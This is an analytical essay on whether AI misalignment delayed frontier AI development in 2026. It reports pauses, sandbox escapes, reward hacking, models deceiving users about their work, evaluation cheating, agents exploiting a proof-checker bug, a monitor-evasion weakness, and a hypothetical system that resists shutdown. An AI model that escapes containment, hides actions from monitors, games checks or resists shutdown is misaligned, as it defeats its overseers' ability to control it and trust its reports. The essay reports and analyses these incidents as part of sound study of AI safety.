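Aschenbrenner's prediction that safety would be ambiguous looks better. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data so METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research and whether this was dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

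METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that its public version omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what to make of it, so publishing everything would not have settled the matter.

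METR was assessing the speed of research here, not whether the models share their developers' goals, and speed should if anything be easier to measure. This uncertainty did not keep the models out of use. OpenAI likewise launched GPT-5.6 Sol although the model had cheated so much that METR could not put a reliable number on its abilities. The premise that people will refuse to proceed without confidence has failed so far, because the companies that run these systems and the customers who pay for them have been willing to proceed when the answer was only "probably".

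They might be less willing if the possible harm were greater. Nobody has yet offered them a system that serious experts thought had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, so Aschenbrenner's extreme case remains untested.

### Checking as a limit on AI research

Distrust could also slow the research that leads to later systems. In *From AGI to ASI* (Google DeepMind, first published June 2026 and since revised), Genewein and colleagues say in one sentence that alignment difficulties may act to some degree as a "direct bottleneck to capability development itself", because people can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for research or deployment.

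The sentence is a remark, not a finding. It appears in a list of open research questions, just after Genewein and colleagues say they will assume alignment gets solved so that they can concentrate on technology. They do not estimate how large the bottleneck might be, and their table of seven major bottlenecks has no separate entry for alignment. They are also writing about the step from AGI to superintelligence, so if they are right, alignment could delay superintelligence without having delayed AGI.

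But the mechanism could apply sooner, because AI companies already use AI for much of their research. As AI takes over more of the work, people must either check the results or trust them, and checking takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review already became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer design that when engineers speed up one part of a process, the remaining parts limit the overall gain.

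The effect of distrust is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a research project used to consist only of doing the work, which took a fraction *m* of the time, and checking it, which took the rest. AI can now do the work *s* times faster, but people still do the checking, which takes them a fraction *c* of the project's original time. The project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*c* + *m*/*s*).

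If a research project spends 80% of its time on the work and 20% on checking it, an AI that does the work ten times faster makes the whole project 3.6 times faster. If the staff suspect the AI of hiding its mistakes and spend twice as long checking, the project is only 2.1 times faster. Research that would have taken people five years then takes 2.4 years instead of 1.4, so distrust delays it by a year. A faster AI would hardly help, because with this much checking, even an AI that did its part instantly would make the project only 2.5 times faster.

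Companies can shorten this delay by having several people check different parts of the work at once, and researchers who no longer write code have more time for checking. A company can also check less. Genewein and colleagues point out that human feedback is slow and expensive, which puts pressure on developers to let AI work more independently. A developer that does so avoids the year of delay but accepts the risk. The bottleneck delays AGI only if companies would rather wait than trust an AI they have doubts about.

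Developers also have to establish trust again for each new system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if the next AI will also do alignment research, a safety assessment must estimate both whether that AI is safe and whether people will be able to evaluate its research well enough to judge the system after it. They worry that later systems may defend their conclusions with arguments that no person can follow. If that happened, more checking would not help, and developers would have to choose between trusting the AI and doing without it.

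### How much people intervene now

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their research AI does and how much people still have to supervise. OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents' success rate rose between January and July for tasks of most lengths. But over the preceding six months, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

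By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. A researcher who spent all their time checking would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work, so the staff clearly weren't redoing everything the agents did. At ten times the agent use, they would have about two minutes for each hour.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic sees a risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements.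 OpenAI also used an AI to classify its tasks, and left out those whose outcome was unclear.

These figures show that AI research still needs people, but not that misalignment is the reason. Managers also supervise human interns whose motives nobody doubts. A researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, the original request left something out, the first results suggested a better idea, or the agent has faked a result. Only the last of these is misalignment, and OpenAI did not publish why its researchers stepped in.

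The agents needed more steering on more complex tasks, as one would expect if they lacked skill. Anthropic's *Economic Research* similarly found that Claude succeeds less often for customers as their tasks get longer. But a misaligned agent would also have more opportunities to cut corners in a longer task, so the pattern does not rule out misalignment.

Another Anthropic study suggests that people supervise models partly because the models lack information. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude for programming. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. An expert's instructions could easily prevent a model from misunderstanding the task, but they would not improve its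 goals.

A company could measure the delay due to distrust by comparing the time its staff spend reviewing an AI's code with the time they spend reviewing code by a person who makes as many honest mistakes. Any extra time spent on the AI's code would be due to distrust. Neither company has published such a comparison.

Anthropic's monitoring figures concern misbehaviour more directly, and they suggest that guarding against it currently takes few working hours. About 30,000 agents work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks each of their actions before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August the monitor blocked one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month, though some may have been accidents or false alarms.

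A second system reads records of the agents' work afterwards and picks out one or two in every thousand, about 100,000 a week, for further automatic review. Only about 50 of these reach a person, which is at most about one in a million of all the records. Ten people could deal with them even if each record took a whole day.

The computing power used for safety work causes a slightly larger delay. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety work. If costs fall fourfold a year, moving that 6% to capability research would produce a given model about two weeks sooner.

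These costs are low because AI does nearly all of the monitoring, so they will stay low only while people trust the AI monitors. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some reason for hope. A group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. But several agents objected without being told to. They pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the conference's organisers and finally staged a boycott. The objectors had no power to stop the cheating, and Genewein and colleagues warn that AI referees would need protection against collusion and persuasion.

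Trust may matter more for OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. An intern is still useful if it needs frequent correction, but a researcher is much less useful if somebody must check its every result. OpenAI concedes that it can't assume safety work will keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

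### High-stakes work and quick adoption

Distrust may have a larger effect outside the AI companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did, and that safety concerns slow its spread in work where mistakes have serious consequences. One example is a program that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that have had such experiences have good reason to test the next program slowly.

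This supports a forecast that wide deployment will come later, but it is little evidence about when the first AGI will exist. It also concerns reliability more than alignment. The sepsis program was wrong, but it was not pursuing a goal of its own. Even if AGI were perfectly aligned, hospitals would still want to see how often it made mistakes.

In other work people have adopted imperfect systems very quickly. The Next Web reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's programming agent was making 2.6 million changes a week to public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, or 4.5% of all such changes. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in response to earlier figures of this kind that many people try AI but few rely on it. A survey they cite found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Their argument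 has since become weaker for programmers. The median researcher at OpenAI now uses more than $600 worth of computing a day on AI agents.

The two observations are compatible, because mistakes cost far more in some jobs than in others. Suppose a person does a task for $400 and an AI does it for $20, but the AI makes a serious mistake 5% of the time. Assume also that checking catches every mistake.

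| Cost of a mistake | Cost of checking | Cheapest choice | Expected cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | Use the AI unchecked | $70 |
| $1 million | $100 | Use the AI and check | $120 |
| $1 million | $400 | Have a person do it | $400 |

Much programming is like the first two rows. Automatic tests make checking quick, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change. In the last row, checking takes as long as doing the work, and people would use the AI unchecked only if it made a serious mistake less than once in about 2,600 tasks. To be 95% confident of that, a hospital would need to see almost 8,000 tasks in a row without a serious mistake.

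Even a successful trial would be enough only for a system that behaves the same way in use as it did in the trial. A misaligned system might behave well until it detected that the trial was over, in which case no number of successful tests would establish that it was safe. This is the strongest reason to expect the alignment problem, and not just unreliability, to delay AGI's use in medicine, banking or government.

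AI research is much more like programming than medicine. No regulator has to approve each use of an agent in a company's own laboratory, and most failed experiments waste only computing time. Distrust is therefore likely to limit the use of AI least in the research that leads to later systems, unless accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face persuade companies that mistakes in their own laboratories can also do serious harm.

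## Pauses and cancelled releases at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI temporarily stopped some of its research because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions in security tests. These pauses, and a few others in 2026, were the first direct test of whether misaligned behaviour delays work on the most advanced models.

Only pauses and cancelled releases caused by misaligned goals support the claim that the alignment problem will delay artificial general intelligence. Companies also stop work because their computer security is weak or they fear customers will misuse a model, and both problems would remain even if every model were aligned. Escapes from test environments are hard to classify because they happen only when a model will do something forbidden and the company has left it a way to do so.

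### Reward hacking and long tasks

Anthropic had already lost some training time to misalignment in February. While training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught these habits and continued from an earlier copy of the model. This is a clear case of misalignment delaying training, though only slightly, because it involved no escape or attempted misuse.

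A longer interruption followed in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for about a month. Staff had been producing environments faster than the company could check them. They had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic rebuilt the software behind the environments, found problems in more than a tenth of them, and repaired those before using them again.

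The freeze applied to changes in the environments, not to training itself, and Anthropic did not say whether the freeze delayed any models. Anthropic also spent some of the month on ordinary quality control, since several of the faults were broken tasks that it would have wanted to repair even if it cared only about capability.

In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to help. Most teams had finished by early summer. The company was worried that Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. Much of this work had nothing to do with misalignment, because aligning Mythos would not have made it less worth stealing.

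OpenAI's first disclosed case involved a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company gave some staff access to the model, which sometimes got round restrictions to finish its tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the company suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, built a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI did not say how long the suspension lasted, only that access had been back for several weeks. The suspension covered internal use, and OpenAI mentioned no halt to training.

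Earlier models had given up when they met the same kind of restriction. The new model's persistence made it better at mathematics but also exposed a problem that weaker models had not shown. The problem was one of capability as well as goals. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI would have had to fix this forgetting anyway to sell a model for long tasks.

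### The pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI went further in response to the break-in and paused some of its training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, and work on products for customers continued.

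OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The paper does not say when the hold on the large run began, but even if it began at the time of the break-in, in mid-July, it lasted less than seven weeks.

Sam Altman explained that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, all three possible causes were present: the models that broke into Hugging Face had acted against their developers' intentions, the sandbox had failed to hold them, and in early August OpenAI also found that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Astra had played no part in the break-in, but many experiments with it stayed on hold until staff could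 move them to more secure systems.

Misalignment caused the two-week pause in the sense that aligned models would not have broken in during the July test, and OpenAI would then probably not have paused. But OpenAI spent much of that time strengthening its sandboxes and extending its monitoring, so the length of the pause depended largely on how long it takes to contain a model. It is therefore weak evidence of how long alignment takes.

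The hold on the largest run is better evidence that the alignment problem will delay artificial general intelligence. OpenAI said it was using smaller runs in the meantime to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Because the hold applies to training, it could delay the creation of a more capable model as well as its release.

By September, OpenAI had reported that in a test modelled on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. Little of that improvement can have come from the pause, since OpenAI credited it to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training. However, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

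In mid-August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But on 31 August it disclosed that it had stopped several kinds of work after learning that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that this made Anthropic the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a training pause.

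Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks while other training continued. The company told Axios that it had paused the environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, although some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

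Anthropic changed its mind about the causes of these incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because an outside partner had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet and the models seemed to treat everything they saw as simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a task, and it counted both as misalignment. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the tests properly.

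Anthropic evidently resumed most of its training, with better monitors and sandboxes, before it had solved the alignment problem. In a simulation of one of the incidents, its newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Claude Mythos 5. The company warned that such simulations may be a poor guide to real behaviour.

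### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again in September, this time more widely. On 20 September, a research model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. A monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards.

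The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October. The pause did not affect finished products. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, during the pause.

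The problem again came from both the model's behaviour and a weakness in the company's security, and OpenAI again worked mainly on the security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of its research systems. The models found flaws nobody had known about, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training.

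One restriction has stayed in place after the pause. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them an "offline world" of stored web pages to practise on. The company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. If it is right, the restriction should cause little delay once the offline version exists.

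OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company depends on sandboxes during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Containment is therefore a partial substitute for alignment, because a company can keep training a model it doesn't trust if it can contain it. This shortens the delay that misalignment would otherwise cause.

Containment may become a less reliable substitute for alignment as models improve, since a model that can find unknown flaws for OpenAI could also exploit them. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training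 after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. If containment failed often enough, companies would have to rely on alignment instead, and the pauses could become much longer.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The new model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking for permission. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying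 within its authority and telling users about its work.

Misalignment is easier to isolate as a cause of the cancellation than of the pauses. A different model had caused the September incident, and the reasons OpenAI gave for the cancellation did not include hackers or other malicious customers. Jain also said that GPT-6.1 had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. If that trade-off gets worse as models take on longer tasks, each gain in capability will need more alignment work before a company can sell the model.

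OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel. According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users. Even a company with no interest in safety might have held back an agent that customers couldn't trust to report accurately on its own work. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its cheating. The company may have raised its standard after the summer's incidents, or GPT-6.1's faults may have been more obvious in everyday use.

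The cancellation delayed the sale of a model that already existed. OpenAI hoped to do more reinforcement learning on GPT-6.1's pretrained base model, so it would not have to repeat the pretraining. On 18 November it said it was still holding back GPT-6.1, which made the release at least two and a half weeks late. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

### How much progress the stoppages cost

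Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's own estimates of the trend since 2024 are 14 and 15 points a year. At these rates, a stoppage that halted all progress for two weeks would leave scores between 0.5 and 0.6 of a point lower than they would otherwise have been.

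| Stoppage | Length | Cost in index points if all progress had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, discarded training, February | 3 days | 0.1 |
| Anthropic, freeze on training environments, April | About a month | 1.2–1.3 |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on models for release, summer | 2 weeks | 0.5–0.6 |
| OpenAI, largest planned run, until 28 August | Under 7 weeks | At most about 2 |
| OpenAI, most capable models, September | 11 days | 0.4–0.5 |

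These figures are crude, and most are probably too high. None of the stoppages halted all of a company's progress. Researchers could still develop ideas, run smaller experiments and work on other models, as OpenAI's staff did when the August rules limited their use of Astra. New chips also kept arriving, so a run that started a few weeks late could use more computing power. The rows can't simply be added together, because two of OpenAI's stoppages overlapped and a delay at one company doesn't necessarily delay its rivals.

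The table omits some of the lost time and money. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its staff had to examine each suspended experiment separately before restarting it, so some experiments were idle for more than two weeks. The engineers who rebuilt the sandboxes could have been doing other work. The investigation of the break-in was cheap by comparison. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company that trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips.

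The index stayed on trend in September 2026, but the pauses may still have had an effect. OpenAI already had a version of Astra to test by 7 August, so the summer pause could have affected only the last part of its training. The September pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 came after Astra received its score. The trend also follows the best model from any company, so a better release from a rival while OpenAI was waiting would have hidden OpenAI's delay.

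An effect of half a point would be hard to detect. Epoch scored OpenAI's o1 model at 142.3 in one edition of its tables and 142.7 in a later one, a difference equal to about ten days of progress. No one knows how the index would have changed without the pauses, either. AI was doing more of the companies' research by 2026, which might otherwise have pushed the index above its earlier trend.

The safeguards that OpenAI kept could delay it more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If that applied to everything the company does, it would cause a delay of about seven weeks, like the 20% development tax in the earlier example. The true delay must be shorter, because much of OpenAI's computing goes to work that doesn't need monitoring. A company that always uses 20% more computing stays about seven weeks behind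 where it could have been, and falls further behind only if monitoring takes a growing share.

Adding these seven weeks to the longest possible hold on the large run and the 11 days in September gives about three and a half months. This is a high estimate of OpenAI's delay, since it assumes that every day lost on one project delayed everything else. It also attributes the whole delay to misalignment, though some of the security work would have been needed anyway to keep out human attackers. Even so, the total is much smaller than several of the revisions forecasters have made to their own dates for AGI.

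### Safety cases before training continues

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, OpenAI proposed a more permanent check on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI conceded that AI developers can't yet make theirs as rigorous, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

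The proposal would let several senior people, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Training would also stop automatically if nobody responded to a serious alarm in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. The guidelines would therefore affect when a more capable system first exists, unlike most of the restrictions on Astra.

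How much time the reviews would add depends on whether they can overlap with other work. A company could prepare most of the documents for its next run during the current one and lose almost no time. But some of the evidence has to come from the model in training, and the run may have to stop while people examine it. Suppose a company does six runs a year, one after another, and each review adds a week. A year's work then takes 58 weeks, and an AGI that was three years away would arrive about four months late. Regular reviews, unlike a single pause, cause a longer delay the further away AGI is.

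Vetoes would make the delay less predictable. If three people each independently blocked one run in 20, together they would block about one in seven. They would probably share many of the same worries, so the figure would be lower. A blocked run could cause a delay of anywhere from a few days, if the team only had to repair some training tasks, to many months, if nobody knew how to correct the model.

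Two of the recommendations could cause longer delays as models improve. Developers would have to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if this happens too often. More capable models may be better at recognising tests, which would make this limit harder to meet. Developers would also have to trace everything they had used a misaligned model for, including producing training data for other models and grading their answers. If they discovered the misalignment late, they might have to retrain several later models as well as the misaligned one.

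By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and said that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but it did not say by how much. The effect will depend on how strictly the company applies them. The people with a veto work for a company that loses money when a run stops, although the proposal would use performance reviews to hold each run's managers accountable for its safety. OpenAI could also abandon the rule. In February Anthropic abandoned its own commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). All the 2026 pauses of known length ended within weeks, so neither company has yet had to decide whether to delay a frontier run for a year.

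## Whether rivals and governments would accept a delay

If a company put off a frontier training run for a year, AGI would arrive a year later only if nobody else built it in the meantime. The delay can't be longer than the company's lead over the next capable developer that carries on.

### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the latest date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better.

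This test was lenient because Epoch resampled its benchmark results and treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag would have been longer, at six months. Six months fits the average gap of 8 points better, since the best models gain 14 or 15 points a year and so take between six and seven months to gain 8.

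Open models may trail the best closed models by more than six months. Epoch warns that companies don't always release their best closed models and that open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. A forum analysis, *how far behind are open models*, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives later estimates of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The newsletter Interconnects cites a range of three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1, but notes that such comparisons use simple test set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

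The length of the delay also depends on who agrees to wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the paper estimates that the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a sceptical report on his second essay.

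| Who waits | Who may carry on | Longest delay | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading American company | Another American company | A few months | Amodei |
| All developers of closed models | Developers of open models | 4–6 months | Epoch AI |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | 6–12 months | Amodei |
| American and Chinese companies | Developers elsewhere | About 2 years | Scher and colleagues |

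These limits assume that the follower has enough chips and money to reach AGI and doesn't depend on the leader's work. The second assumption is doubtful, because a follower can read the leader's research, steal its models, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants stronger measures against theft and unauthorised distillation, which he evidently thinks help Chinese companies keep up.

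Suppose the leader stops when it is 24 months from AGI. A follower *L* months behind first catches up to that point, then continues at a fraction *r* of its former speed because it has nobody left to copy. AGI arrives late by

*L* + 24 × (1/*r* − 1) months,

if the leader waits that long. With *L* at four months, the delay is four months for a fully independent follower. It is 10 months if the follower slows to 80% of its former speed and 28 months if it slows to half. How much followers depend on the leader could therefore matter more than how far behind they are.

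### A model of the race

A developer that wants to be careful may still cut its precautions when a rival is close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much competing teams would cut theirs.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a weaker team can win by being less careful. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

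Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider first a race in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by *ε*. The gain equals the cost, and no team wants to change its safety further, when

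*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams and greater enmity make everyone less careful. A larger *μ* makes them more careful, because ability then decides most races and a team gains little by skimping.

The formulas for the three cases Armstrong and colleagues studied give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
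|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because a team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. Less enmity greatly reduces the risk. If *e* falls to 0.5, the 60% in the first row falls to 20%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is large, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak and desperate.

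The model contains no dates, but *s* can stand for the share of the necessary precautions that a team takes the time to complete. If completing all of them took a year, five teams that knew nothing about one another would each choose 40% and spend about five months on them, so competition would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

Real companies can see one another's benchmark scores, so they are closest to the last row. The model has a single race with one winner, but real companies release many AI systems, so a company that loses one round can still be cautious in the next.

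### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect AGI to arrive misaligned

Yudkowsky doubts that caution by the leading developers would solve the problem. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, published his list of reasons for expecting people to fail at alignment. He writes there that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If all the powerful developers refrain, he says, this "just delays this time limit", unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide.

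For the same reason, he thinks building a weak, safe system and stopping there would achieve little, because somebody else would build a dangerous one a few months later. In his view, the first developers would need an AI powerful enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one, and a system that powerful would be very hard to align.

Yudkowsky's argument allows for some delay. If the leading developers held back and the next ones took two years to catch up, AGI would arrive up to two years later. He gives the delay little weight because he expects it to end in the same catastrophe, but a forecaster interested only in the date would have to include it.

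Soares gives a different reason to expect no delay, which is that developers may not know they should wait. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, allow people to shut them down and answer moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to master subjects far outside its training. It keeps its skills in the new situations but no longer allows people to shut it down.

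Soares argues that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think effectively, while nothing comparable draws it towards the goals its developers intended. He thinks that once AGI exists, humanity will probably wipe itself out by accident within a few years unless something drastic prevents it. Yet a company that relied on tests to decide whether to proceed would let OpenMind's system through on schedule, so a severe alignment problem would cause no delay.

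The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against this, because misbehaviour appeared in systems short of AGI and companies stopped work in response. But companies can only respond to the failures they see, and Soares expects the worst ones to appear late. He concedes that this is inconvenient, because people who are sceptical now may see little that would change their minds until it is too late.

### What companies have done about their rivals

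Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense for a single company, since a developer with no lead would barely delay artificial general intelligence by stopping. But if every company followed the same rule, none would pause when its competitors were close.

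Amodei made a similar argument about countries in January, when Semafor reported that he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi interpreted him as saying that others would go ahead regardless.

By September, Amodei wanted everyone to slow down. He said that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning capable agents. He now thought researchers could use extra time well, and set out three steps towards gaining "an extra year or two". The first was for each company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, the second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He called the plan "pacing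 the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter by employees of AI companies.

A company is more likely to keep an agreement if the evaluators can tell it whether its rivals are doing the same. In the race model, knowing a rival's capability usually increases the danger, but these evaluators would mainly check safety practices and commitments. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams that trust one another could agree to take more precautions than competition would allow.

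In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. But supporting the idea required little of them. Amodei himself wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need help from governments.

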